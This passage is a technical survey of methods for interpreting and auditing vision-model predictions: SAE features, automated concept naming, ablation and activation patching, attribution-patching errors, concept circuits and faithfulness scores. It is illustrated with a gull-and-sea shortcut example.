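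To check whether features are easier to interpret than neurons, the researchers mixed visualisations of both, 640 per layer, and rated each one "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) without knowing which type it was. They also wrote a short explanation for each rating. Then 16 students with no background in the field did the same task for about two hours each. Both groups rated features as clearly more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

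Features were less interpretable in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. Middle-layer features often represented abstract things, such as a vanishing point or the narrow space between two objects, and took a lot of effort to understand. This is a problem for auditing, because a circuit has to connect colours and lines in the early layers to objects in the late layers through the middle layers, whose features are hardest to name.

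Early features mostly respond to single patches. One in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within one patch. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of animals that look very different from one another. In all three models, the most common features shift from colours and lines in the early layers to objects in the late ones. The annotators also had categories for features that respond to several unrelated things and for features in which they found no pattern.

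The ratings measure whether people thought they could see a pattern, not whether the pattern they described is the one that activates the feature. The researchers cross-checked one another's labels and grouped similar features to reduce mistakes, but acknowledge that the process remains subjective. Two annotators can also agree on a wrong label if both saw the same misleading images.

### Looking names up in a vocabulary

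Annotating every feature in a dozen dictionaries by hand would take a very long time. *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) automates the work with ViSAE, a toolbox that also traces how the named concepts affect one another. It includes 64,000 probing images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. The vocabulary has four levels, loosely modelled on areas of the brain's visual system: simple properties such as "red" and "edges"; textures and shapes such as "striped" and "round"; objects and their parts; and scene-level concepts such as "jumping" or "above".

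ViSAE trains an SAE on the model's activations for the probing images. It then uses these images to place each feature in the embedding space of CLIP, where pictures and words have comparable vectors, and names it with a matching entry from the vocabulary. A feature that is active on pictures of leaping dogs, horses and children would be placed near "jumping". Once the features are named, ViSAE can identify the concepts in a new photograph without further human work. In a picture of a school bus, it finds colours such as "yellow" and "gray" in the early layers, then "grid" and "round", then "vehicle", "lights" and "sign", and finally "bus" and "school".

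According to the abstract of *Inside the Visual Mind*, the probing suite improves the accuracy of interpretations by 28.7% over existing concept sets and covers concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet. The abstract doesn't define accuracy or specify whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points. The figure supports the claim that this vocabulary works better than earlier ones, but an auditor can't use it to determine how many of the names on a given graph are right.

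A look-up can only return words in its list. It would probably label the first-layer feature for corners aligned with the patch grid "edges" or "corner", and it might label the feature for the space between two objects with the name of one of them. The residual replacement study used human annotators partly for this reason, arguing that automatic methods based on CLIP miss subtle concepts that CLIP represents poorly. Naming features with CLIP is also somewhat circular when CLIP is the model being audited. If its training has tied gulls closely to the sea, pictures of gulls may lie close to the word "sea" in its embedding space, and the association that the auditor wants to detect would then affect the naming step.

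Language models that accept images can name concepts without a fixed list, and they can decline to answer. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) gives such a model an image with the active region highlighted and asks what the region depicts. The model is instructed to say that it can't produce a description if the region is empty or contains only a few noisy spots. An unnamed node is less harmful than one with a confident wrong name, so auditors would do well to insist on this option.

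### Scoring ambiguity and narrating the result

Some units have several meanings, and giving each unit only one name hides this. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this ambiguity in *CoE* (Chain-of-Explanation). They use channels of convolutional networks, mainly ResNet-152, rather than SAE features, but the procedure would work for either.

For each channel they collect the 15 image patches most relevant to it. The language model GPT-4o describes every patch with three short terms, which can refer to colour, material, object, scene or any of nine other aspects. A smaller language model merges terms that mean the same. If $p_i$ is the share of term $i$ among all the descriptions and $n$ is the number of different terms, the ambiguity score is the normalised entropy

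$$H=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i}{\log n}$$

A channel whose patches all get different terms scores 1. One channel that mostly responds to sharks, water and the colour blue scored 0.81. When there are fewer than 15 different terms, the method adds dummy terms, each with a count of one, which keeps the score above zero in practice. Even a channel whose 15 patches all received the same three terms would score about 0.70, so the shark channel is more focused than it seems from its score.

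Yu and colleagues asked people which channel was more ambiguous in each of 300 pairs. The answers matched the ambiguity score in 75% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The average channel in ResNet-152 had 13 distinct meanings. Ambiguity was highest in the third of the network's four stages, which fits annotators' difficulty with the middle layers of transformers.

To explain a prediction, the method finds the most relevant channels in each stage. For each channel, a language model picks the meaning that best suits a caption of the image. GPT-4 then turns the sequence of meanings into a paragraph, using the caption, the correct label and the network's prediction. One such paragraph explains why the network labelled a tench, a kind of fish, as a mosquito net. Channels for "fish" were active in the middle of the network, but a channel for "net" had the highest relevance in the last stage.

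GPT-4o rated 500 of these explanations at 5.06 out of 6 on average, and human judges rated 100 of them at 5.04. A baseline that used existing human annotations of the channels scored 3.14 with GPT-4o and 2.62 with the human judges. Most of the improvement came from choosing a meaning that fits the caption, since the scores without that step were 3.25 and 3.34.

Choosing the meaning that fits the picture calls for caution, because it makes an explanation more convincing whether or not that meaning is what activated the channel. The "net" in the tench example is channel 697 of the last stage, which the paper elsewhere uses as its example of a highly ambiguous unit, with a score of 0.95 when a different method selected the patches. The judges rated accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding, but the rating didn't involve changing the network to test whether the explanation held. The language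 model also had the correct answer while writing, so it could produce a sensible account of the mistake even from poor evidence.

### Testing a name on new images

A name is useful only if it predicts when the feature will be active. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested names this way in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They showed GPT-4.1 some images on which a feature was active and others on which it was not, and asked for a description. Using only that description, GPT-4.1 then judged whether the feature would be active on each of up to 200 new images. Half of the new images activated the feature, so random answers would score about 50% on F1, a measure that combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of active images that receive a "yes".

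They used the test to compare ways of choosing the example images. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for features of DINOv3 (faces and satellite images) and of a model for tissue slides. The percentiles rank activation strength among images that activate the feature.

| Examples shown | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
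| Above the 50th percentile | 62.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 64.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Only the strongest | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

On real images, the strongest activations gave the worst descriptions, even though they are what most visualisations show. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to outliers. A feature for tissue that has taken up little stain may be most active on an empty slide, which has no stain because it has no tissue. The images that activate a feature most strongly are also too similar to show what its different uses have in common. In the gull example, a feature whose top images all show open sea might also be moderately active on blue sky. If that activation contributed to the prediction, the name "sea" would mislead the auditor. A simple precaution is to look at examples from the whole range of activations.

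Even the best settings scored only around 70%, and the language model's limited ability to interpret images is probably not the main reason. When Meissen and colleagues replaced the SAE features with directions trained to detect known facial attributes, automatic descriptions scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true names. So the procedure finds good names where they exist, and many SAE features may not correspond to anything a short phrase can capture.

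Predicting activations on new photographs still can't separate concepts that always occur together. If nearly all gulls in the data are at sea, "gull" and "sea" will predict a feature's activity about equally well. One remedy is to generate pairs of images that differ only in the concept. On synthetic faces, this raised the score from 65.9% with random contrast images to 67.2%, since an image generator can easily add or remove glasses. On satellite images, it lowered the score from 69.6% to 65.2%. Meissen and colleagues point out that it's unclear what the counterpart of "open water" would be, which makes the remedy hard to apply to backgrounds.

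Synthetic images offer more control when the concept is simple. In the residual replacement study, the researchers had labelled some early features of the supervised ViT as curve detectors, and they tested this label with synthetic images of curves at many angles. Each of these features in the second layer was active at a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. This is much stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking patches, because the researchers chose what varied.

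Another way to test a feature's name is to change the feature and observe the prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) describes a feature labelled "blue feathers" that was active on a photograph of a blue jay. Suppressing it changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird from the same family, which is consistent with the label. But suppressing a feature for blue things in general might have had the same effect, so a further test is whether the feature stays inactive on a blue car. Klotz and colleagues change the image instead. They match features to annotated concepts, then change specific attributes in the image and check whether the matched features respond.

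### Images made to activate a feature

Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation to make their images for the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1, adjusting the pixels to maximise the neuron's activation. The residual replacement study did not use this method, because it tends to be less informative than real images and produces less interpretable results on vision transformers.

It can also be manipulated. Because the generated images look unlike any photograph, a developer can add units to a network that respond only to such images and determine what the visualisation shows, without changing how the network treats photographs. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 in *Don't trust your eyes*. Gradient heatmaps have a similar weakness. Examples from a real collection are harder to fake in this way, provided the auditor chooses the collection.

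### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Retraining an SAE from different random starting weights (a different seed) gives a different dictionary. Some differences, such as the order of the features, are harmless, but others change which concepts the dictionary contains. Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* retrained SAEs with new seeds and different mixtures of images and text. Frequently active concepts remained remarkably stable, while rare and specific ones could change drastically.

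This pattern is a problem for audits because a shortcut such as a hospital tag may occur in only a small share of images, so its feature is likely to be among the unstable ones. One dictionary might contain a clean "tag" feature, while another might spread the tag over "white rectangle", "letters" and the error term. If the auditor uses the second, the trace will contain no "tag" feature even though the classifier hasn't changed. Training several dictionaries and looking for the shortcut in each would reveal the problem, but would take several times as much compute. In the residual replacement study, training the SAEs for each model took 12 to 14 hours on one graphics card.

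Researchers have also tried to make the dictionaries more stable. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each direction that an SAE learns to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, so training can't drift towards directions far from anything the model produces. In the paper's rabbit example, the restricted SAE learned separate features for ears, face, body and paws, with more structure than the features of an ordinary TopK SAE. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes sparse coding as another way to find consistent concepts. It also distinguishes two ways in which SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree. They may divide the same image among their features differently, and a feature in one may have no counterpart in the other that responds to the same things. The first problem would change the trace of a single photograph, and the second would make it impossible to compare two traces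 node by node.

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on the same ImageNet images with five vision transformers of the same size. They found that SAE quality varied mainly with the transformer and less with how the SAE was trained. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that produces readable features on CLIP will work as well on another classifier.

### Choosing the names first

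In *Concept-SAE*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose a list of concepts, such as parts of a face, before training instead of naming features afterward. For every training image, a vision-language model labels whether each concept is present, and a segmentation model marks where it is. They then train one unit per concept, called a concept token (distinct from a patch token), to predict the concept's presence and location from the network's activations. A set of "free tokens", trained like an ordinary SAE, reconstructs whatever the listed concepts leave out.

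Because the training includes locations, the concept tokens should respond less to whatever surrounds the concept. Ding and colleagues tested this with facial concepts on ResNet-18. They divided the concept tokens' error in reconstructing the background by their error in reconstructing the face, so a ratio above 1 means that the tokens represent the face better. The ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47 in the three layers tested, against 0.98 to 1.02 for an earlier method trained only on whether a concept was present. For vision transformers, the paper reports how uncertain the concept scores were on correct and incorrect predictions. On face photographs, the scores were slightly more uncertain for incorrect predictions, with an entropy of 0.273 against 0.248 in the first layer. On ImageNet, the first layer showed the opposite, 0.217 against 0.225, so high uncertainty would be a weak sign of an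 incorrect prediction at best.

Fixing the names solves part of the problem, since the "beard" unit has the same intended meaning in every training run. But the unit can learn to detect a beard in the activations even if the classifier never uses that information, so the presence of a concept token is no evidence that it affects the prediction. The names also depend on the two models that supplied the labels, including their mistakes. The list contains only concepts that somebody thought to include. If "sticker" is missing, it ends up among the free tokens, where Ding and colleagues, too, had to search by hand for features with a clear meaning.

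## Measuring the effect of one concept on another

Explaining a prediction requires knowing how concepts in earlier layers affect those in later ones, as well as which concepts are active in each layer. On the gull photograph, an SAE might find "white feathers" and "blue" in an early layer and "seabird" in a later one, but the model could have computed "seabird" from either early concept or both. Each edge in a trace therefore needs a weight for how much the earlier concept contributes to the later one. The most direct way to get this weight is to change the earlier concept inside the network, keep everything else in its layer the same, and measure how much the later concept changes.

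### ViSAE's tracing step

ViSAE, the toolbox from Li and colleagues, does this for one concept at a time:

1. Run the model on the photograph up to layer $L$ and use that layer's SAE to get an activation for each concept.
2. Set one concept's activation to zero and decode the others back into an ordinary activation vector.
3. Run the next transformer block on that vector.
4. Apply the SAE of layer $L+1$ and record how far each concept's activation has dropped.

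If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction with all its concepts, $\hat x_{\setminus s}$ is the same reconstruction without concept $s$, and $z_t$ is the resulting activation of concept $t$ one layer later, the weight of the edge is

$$w_{s\to t}=z_t(\hat x)-z_t(\hat x_{\setminus s})$$

Both terms need to start from the SAE's reconstruction, because if the first term started from the model's original activations, every drop would also include the reconstruction error.

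In the school bus example, the concepts at one layer include "sign", "vehicle", "lights" and "trees", and those at the next include "stop sign", "bus", "flashing lights" and "school". To weigh the edges that leave "sign", ViSAE sets "sign" to zero and runs one block. If "stop sign" then fell from 5 to 1 and "bus" from 6 to 5.5, the edges to them would have weights of 4 and 0.5. ViSAE then restores "sign" and repeats the step with "vehicle". Four such runs give all 16 edges between the two sets of concepts. An auditor would check the edges from "trees" closely, because a large weight on the edge to "bus" would suggest that the model relies on roadside scenery to recognize a bus.

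A heavy edge may mean only that information persisted from one layer to the next. In the school bus trace, for example, "yellow" and "green" appear at more than one layer. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so most of "yellow" passes through a block unchanged, and setting it to zero lowers "yellow" at the next layer even if the block did nothing with it. The same can happen between two different concepts whose directions overlap, such as "sign" and "stop sign".

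Recording only drops also misses suppression. If "trees" suppresses "bus", removing "trees" makes "bus" rise. A graph that records only drops would therefore have no edge between the two dog-head pathways in InceptionV1 that inhibit each other.

### Zero, mean or median

Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed neutral value, and the result depends on the value chosen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component such as an attention head. If a head's output is always close to 10, the later layers have learned to work with 10. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) argues that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal, and that the mean better represents missing information because it is the best general guess at an unseen value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster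 Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so aggressive that a circuit needed more components to keep performing well.

The choice between zero, the mean and the median as a baseline matters less for sparse features, which are inactive most of the time. If "water" has an activation of 4 on 5% of patches and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.2 and its median is 0, so all three baselines have nearly the same effect. The median is useful for components that are usually active but occasionally take extreme values, which would distort the mean. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, lists all three as common constants for replacing input features and uses zero.

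The mean also depends on which images the researcher averages over. Suppose the strongest "water" activation is 4 in an image with water and 0 in an image without it. Because 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on water, the mean over waterbird images is 3.8. Mean ablation would then change the gull's activation from 4 to 3.8 and barely affect the prediction, and an auditor could easily conclude that the model ignores the water. If the reference images were split evenly between land and water, the mean would be 2.

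*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes replacements like these from ones that use details of the task, such as the average activation over counterfactual inputs. Activation patching, the technique behind CAAP, takes the replacement value from a second image, which makes the comparison specific.

### Patching from a second image

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, a patching experiment has four ingredients: a clean input, a corrupted input, a place in the network to patch, and a metric. For the gull, the clean image could be the original photograph and the corrupted one the same bird in a car park. The metric $m$ could be the "waterbird" logit minus the "landbird" logit. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one gives the score

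$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the metric $m$ is 6 for the sea image, 1 for the car park image, and 4 for the car park image after copying in "water". The score is $(4-1)/(6-1)=0.6$, so restoring this one concept recovers 60% of the difference. To measure the strength of an edge between two concepts, a researcher can use the later concept's activation as the metric instead of the logits.

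The experiment also works in the opposite direction, by copying the car park's value into the sea run. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score language models' answers, associates this direction ("noising") with necessity and the first ("denoising") with sufficiency. The choice of replacement therefore determines which of the two the experiment tests.

| Replacement for "water" | Question |
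|---|---|
| Zero | What changes if the concept contributes nothing? |
| Mean | What does its value on this image add to its average value on the reference images? |
| Median | What does it add to the middle value, which is zero for most sparse concepts? |
| Car park value, in the sea run | Does the prediction need the sea value? |
| Sea value, in the car park run | Is the sea value enough to restore the prediction? |

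### Finding a comparable image

In language experiments, the second input is often the same sentence with one name replaced, so any difference between the two runs comes from the name. Photographs have no equivalent unit to swap, and replacing a gull with a sparrow changes the outline, colours and shadow all at once. An unrelated photograph of a sparrow would differ everywhere, and the token at a given position might represent a wing in one photograph and sky in the other.

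In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for text in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They kept only prompts that fit a template, so that each position always held the same type of token. To compare image circuits with text circuits, they had to ignore positions within the data, since no single patch corresponds to a given word.

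As an alternative, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This finds components that carry visual information the answer needs, but it can't isolate the water's contribution because the noise removes the bird too. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) instead keeps the image fixed and changes only the prompt, which makes the model answer either from the picture or from prior knowledge. A supervised ViT has no prompt to change. CLIP takes text, but rewording the classes doesn't change any activation in its image encoder, so there would be nothing to patch.

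For an image classifier, the remaining options are to mask the evidence or have an image generator paint over it (inpainting). A grey mask can itself activate concepts, as in the deletion test for heatmaps. Inpainting looks more natural, but the generator might replace the sea with a beach, which would also suggest a waterbird, or change the light on the feathers. The Waterbirds images avoid these problems because they are composites, so an auditor can change the background without altering the bird.

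Drawing the images from scratch gives even more control. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles, each exactly filling one or more image patches, so they could remove an object without changing the rest of the image. They patched single positions between an image with two objects, A and B, and one without B.

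In the early layers, copying B's activations into the picture without B changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, as expected. In the middle layers, copying object A's token had the same effect, even though A was in both pictures. By that point, A's token also contained information about the rest of the scene. In the final layers, only copying the CLS token changed the count. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs. Patching is therefore also affected by the mixing between tokens that limits heatmaps.

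Huang and Chang also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the count from individual tokens. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. An SAE feature could likewise be active without affecting the prediction.

### Redundant evidence

Ablation can also miss a real influence. Suppose "seabird" has the activation $\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the activation of "hooked beak" and $b$ that of "webbed feet", and both are 2. If we set only $a$ to zero, "seabird" stays at 2 because $b$ is still 2, and the same happens if we set only $b$ to zero. Both edges therefore get a weight of zero, although removing both concepts would reduce "seabird" to zero.

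*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes this case as an OR gate and recommends restoring activations instead of removing them. In a run where both are zero, restoring either one brings "seabird" back to 2. If the model needed both concepts, as with $\min(a,b)$, removing either one would reduce "seabird" to zero, while restoring only one would have no effect. It is therefore useful to test both removal and restoration. But the restored amounts are not shares of a total, because in the $\max$ example they add up to 4, twice the actual activation of "seabird".

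In *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) interprets results from a video transformer in terms of this kind of redundancy. The 12-layer model classifies human actions. It correctly labelled two videos "bowling", one in which the ball hits the pins and one in which it rolls into the gutter.

In the ablation experiment, Chereddy set to zero the 313 tokens (10%) that contributed most to the "bowling" logit. The logit fell only from 17.00 to 16.66 for the strike and from 16.52 to 16.50 for the gutter ball. Chereddy then copied the output of one block at a time from the run on the strike video into the run on the gutter-ball video, and measured how much of the difference between the two videos' activations at layer 11 this restored. In layers 4 to 9, a single MLP block restored 42% to 60% of the difference and a single attention block restored 38% to 54%. Chereddy concludes that the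 model builds up the difference between success and failure across many blocks, and that this redundancy explains why the ablation had so little effect.

The two experiments measure different outcomes, though. The ablation measured the "bowling" logit, and a model can classify a video as bowling without representing whether the pins fell. The patching measured a difference between the activations for two videos with the same label. The small effect of the ablation therefore doesn't show that the signal for success remained after the ablation. Testing that would require ablating blocks and measuring the same activation difference at layer 11.

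The recovery percentages also overstate how well each block restores the signal. They add up to 672% across the 14 blocks in the published table, so they overlap. The measure compares the lengths of two difference vectors and uses their directions only for the sign. If the original difference were $(10,0)$ and patching a block produced $(1,6)$, the recovery would be 61%, although the patch moved the activation only a tenth of the way towards the strike run.

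Evidence for the division of labour in the paper's title is also limited. MLP blocks recovered 2 to 14 percentage points more than attention blocks in layers 4 to 9, but 4 points less in layer 10. The experiment used only one pair of videos, so the difference that the blocks restored could come partly from the background, as Chereddy acknowledges.

### The gradient shortcut

Exact interventions quickly become expensive. If an SAE keeps 32 features active at each of the 197 tokens in ViT-B/16, there are 6,304 active features per layer and about 75,600 in the whole network. Testing the effect of each one on the "waterbird" logit would require 75,600 interventions for a single photograph. Attribution patching estimates all of them from one forward and one backward pass. If $a$ is the activation, $a'$ its replacement and $m$ the metric,

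$$\text{effect}\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a'-a)$$

When the replacement is zero, the estimated drop is the activation times the gradient. Chen and colleagues use this product, $a_s\,\partial a_t/\partial a_s$, as the weight of the edge from concept $s$ to concept $t$. They sum the weights over all token positions because a ViT-B/16 has 196 patches, while language experiments typically use 10 to 20 tokens. The sum makes the graph readable, but a positive effect on one patch can cancel a negative effect on another.

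Gradients save less computation for a whole graph than for the logit alone, because each concept that receives edges needs its own backward pass. Exact ablation may be practical if a researcher removes a concept from all tokens at once and measures the effect only one layer ahead. Gradients save the most computation when each token is treated separately or when edges skip many layers.

The formula assumes that the target keeps changing at its current rate. Many parts of a network have thresholds, where this assumption fails. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a later concept has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1.5)$, and $a=2$. The activation is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so attribution patching predicts a drop of $1\times 2=2.0$ when $a$ goes to zero. The true drop is 0.5, because the target reaches zero at $a=1.5$ and stays there. If the experiment instead starts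 from $a=0$ and restores $a$ to 2, the initial gradient is zero, so the formula wrongly predicts no effect.

Redundancy causes errors too. For $\max(a,b)$ with $a=2.1$ and $b=2$, the gradient assigns the whole effect to $a$, which predicts that setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 2.1. The output actually drops by only 0.1, because the maximum is then $b$.

When nearly all of an attention head's weight is on one patch, a slight change to the input hardly affects that weight. *AtP* (2024) shows that the gradient can then miss components with large effects. It addresses this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

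These errors can be large in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between the estimated and measured effects of edges ($R^2=0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In one GPT-2 circuit, an attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, low enough to be left out of a circuit of 20 heads.

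Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations improves the estimate, as it did for integrated gradients. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 over the last quarter of the path from 0 to 2 and zero before that. The average is 0.25, which gives the correct effect of $0.25\times2=0.5$. The estimate is less exact with only a few points. Nikankin and colleagues use five points between the two inputs; in this example, five evenly spaced values of $a$ from 0.4 to 2 would give 0.8 instead of 0.5.

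Zhang and Wang add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes. On a name-tracking task in GPT-2, this reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the correction into five steps reduced it to 3%. They also derive a reliability score from the size of the second-order term relative to the original estimate. On the ReLU example, the correction and the score both fail if used in a single step, because the second derivative at $a=2$ is zero. The estimate stays at 2.0, and the score marks it as reliable. This failure matters for concept traces because SAEs often switch off weak features with a ReLU or a TopK step.

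Another option is to correct the estimates with a small number of exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that many estimates for the same prompt err in the same direction. They patch a representative sample of components and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use the remaining measurements to test the components with the largest estimates. On the language model Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using every measurement on the largest estimates.

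These error rates come from language models, so they are only a rough guide to concept edges in vision transformers. A sensible audit would use gradients to find candidate edges, then measure the effects of the heaviest ones exactly by ablation. Ablating a random sample of the light edges as well would show how often the gradients missed a real effect.

### Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi, in *Granular Concept Circuits*, presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, apply the same kind of intervention to a model's existing neurons, so they don't need to train an SAE. A neuron here means a channel of a convolutional network or a hidden dimension of a transformer. The method sets a neuron $c$ to zero and measures how far each neuron $t$ in the next layer drops. Apart from a normalisation, the Neuron Sensitivity Score is

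$$S_{c\to t}=\max\big(0,\;a_t-a_t^{\setminus c}\big)$$

where $a_t^{\setminus c}$ is the activation of $t$ without $c$. Like ViSAE's drops, this score leaves out suppression.

A strong influence can connect two neurons with unrelated meanings, so Kwon and colleagues add a Semantic Flow Score. They collect the images that activate each neuron most strongly and calculate what share of the source's images also appear among the target's. If the source has ten such images and the target shares six, the score is 0.6. The method draws an edge only if the influence score and the Semantic Flow Score both pass their thresholds.

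This filter makes circuits easier to read, but it could remove an edge that an auditor needs. A neuron for "blue" might respond most strongly to images of blue cars and clear skies, and a neuron for "waterbird" to images of gulls and ducks. These two sets of images would overlap little even if the first neuron strongly influenced the second, so the circuit would leave out the shortcut.

To build circuits for an image, the method starts from neurons whose activation on that image ranks in the top 1% across all samples, and follows edges forward until none pass the threshold. Each starting neuron gives its own circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. For a cauliflower, a ViT-B/32 had a circuit that began with round patterns and led to round objects such as cherry tomatoes. Because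 the search doesn't start from a class score, it can find concepts that several classes share, such as wheels in tanks and minibuses. It may also find concepts that have no effect on the prediction, and miss weakly active neurons that affect it. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise the general assumption that a neuron's importance follows from the size of its activation.

Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by setting every neuron in them to zero on 100 ImageNet images. Across four convolutional networks, the average logit fell by 8.60. It fell by 2.35 when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and by 1.74 when they chose only neurons outside the circuits. So the circuits contain neurons that matter, but this test would give the same result if every edge between them were wrong.

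A separate experiment removed and inserted edges in the last block of ResNet-50 in order of their sensitivity score. Removing the highest-scoring edges reduced performance and adding them improved it, although performance changed slightly faster with an earlier gradient-based method. In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate. This is evidence that the circuits make sense to people, which was one aim of the Semantic Flow Score.

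The paper also includes a small audit of a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 had labelled a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit with ball-like images raised the "schipperke" logit, as did doubling the activations of a circuit with images of similar dogs. The first result suggests that the ball circuit was suppressing the correct class. The sensitivity score would have missed this influence because it sets negative values to zero.

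## What a faithful trace must show and how it is scored

Besides measuring single edges, an auditor has to judge whether the edges together explain the prediction. Researchers usually call this property faithfulness, but the word covers several claims, and a trace can satisfy some and fail others. Suppose a trace of the gull photograph leads from "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" to "seabird", and then to the "waterbird" logit. Someone who calls this trace faithful could mean any of the following.

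| Claim | Test | How the gull trace could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit alone reproduces the output | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The "waterbird" logit collapses |
| The model loses the output without the circuit | Ablate the circuit | The model still predicts "waterbird" from the sea |
| The inner edges carry the effects drawn | Ablate "hooked beak" and measure "seabird" | "Seabird" hardly changes |
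| The labels are right | Use each label to predict activations on new images | "Hooked beak" is also active on bent twigs |
| The account holds on changed images | Move the bird to a car park | The prediction changes, though beak and feet are still visible |

Most published scores cover only the first two rows.

Whether people find a trace convincing is a separate question from all of these claims. Kwon and colleagues measured this plausibility by asking people whether a circuit's connections seemed appropriate. A path from beak and feet to "waterbird" is very plausible because a birdwatcher would reason that way, but it would look just as plausible if the model had used only the water.

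Faithfulness also comes in degrees, because any interpretation is an approximation that misses some of the model's behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) takes this view, following earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg. For an audit, it matters which behaviour the interpretation misses.

### Causal abstraction

The strictest formal standard is causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a general theory of it. The researcher must propose a small algorithm, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and show that the network responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts. The main test, the interchange intervention, is activation patching in which the algorithm must also predict the outcome.

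For example, the algorithm might have one variable, $B$, which is 1 if the bird has a waterbird's body and 0 otherwise, and output "waterbird" whenever $B=1$. Suppose a researcher believes that a group of features in layer 8 stores $B$. If so, copying the group's activations from a photograph of a gull into the run on a sparrow sets $B$ to 1, and the network should output "waterbird". If the network's output matches the algorithm's in 180 of 200 such swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy is 0.9. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this proportion as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network, and notes that in practice, work on large networks can aim only for an approximate match.

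If every gull is pictured at sea and every sparrow on land, a group of features that encodes "water" instead of the species would pass all 200 swaps. The researcher therefore also needs images of gulls in car parks and sparrows on beaches.

Concept traces rarely meet this standard, because they don't specify an algorithm. For example, edges from "hooked beak" and "webbed feet" to "seabird" don't show whether the model needs both concepts or only one, and the two possibilities lead to different predictions for a gull whose feet are under water.

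### Scoring sufficiency and necessity

Researchers usually settle for two numbers. Let $m(S)$ be the model's output when only the nodes in $S$ keep their activations and a baseline value replaces the rest. If $G$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit, the faithfulness score is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

and completeness applies the same formula to the model without the circuit:

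$$f(G\setminus C)=\frac{m(G\setminus C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

Low completeness is good because it means removing the circuit destroys the output. This measure is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports one minus completeness, so that high values are good on both measures. It defines $m$ as the logit of the target class minus the mean logit of all classes, and uses each feature's median as the baseline.

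Suppose the full model gives the gull a "waterbird" score of 12, the empty circuit gives 2, the circuit alone gives 11, and the model without the circuit gives 7. Faithfulness is $(11-2)/(12-2)=0.9$ and completeness is $(7-2)/(12-2)=0.5$. The circuit is nearly sufficient, but removing it eliminates only half of the 10-point difference between the full model and the empty circuit.

If every node added a fixed amount to the output, the two scores would always sum to 1. Here they sum to 1.4, so the circuit and the rest of the model can partly replace each other. For example, the circuit might consist of the bird's features while features of the sea, outside the circuit, also support "waterbird", a shortcut that an auditor who saw only the 0.9 would miss.

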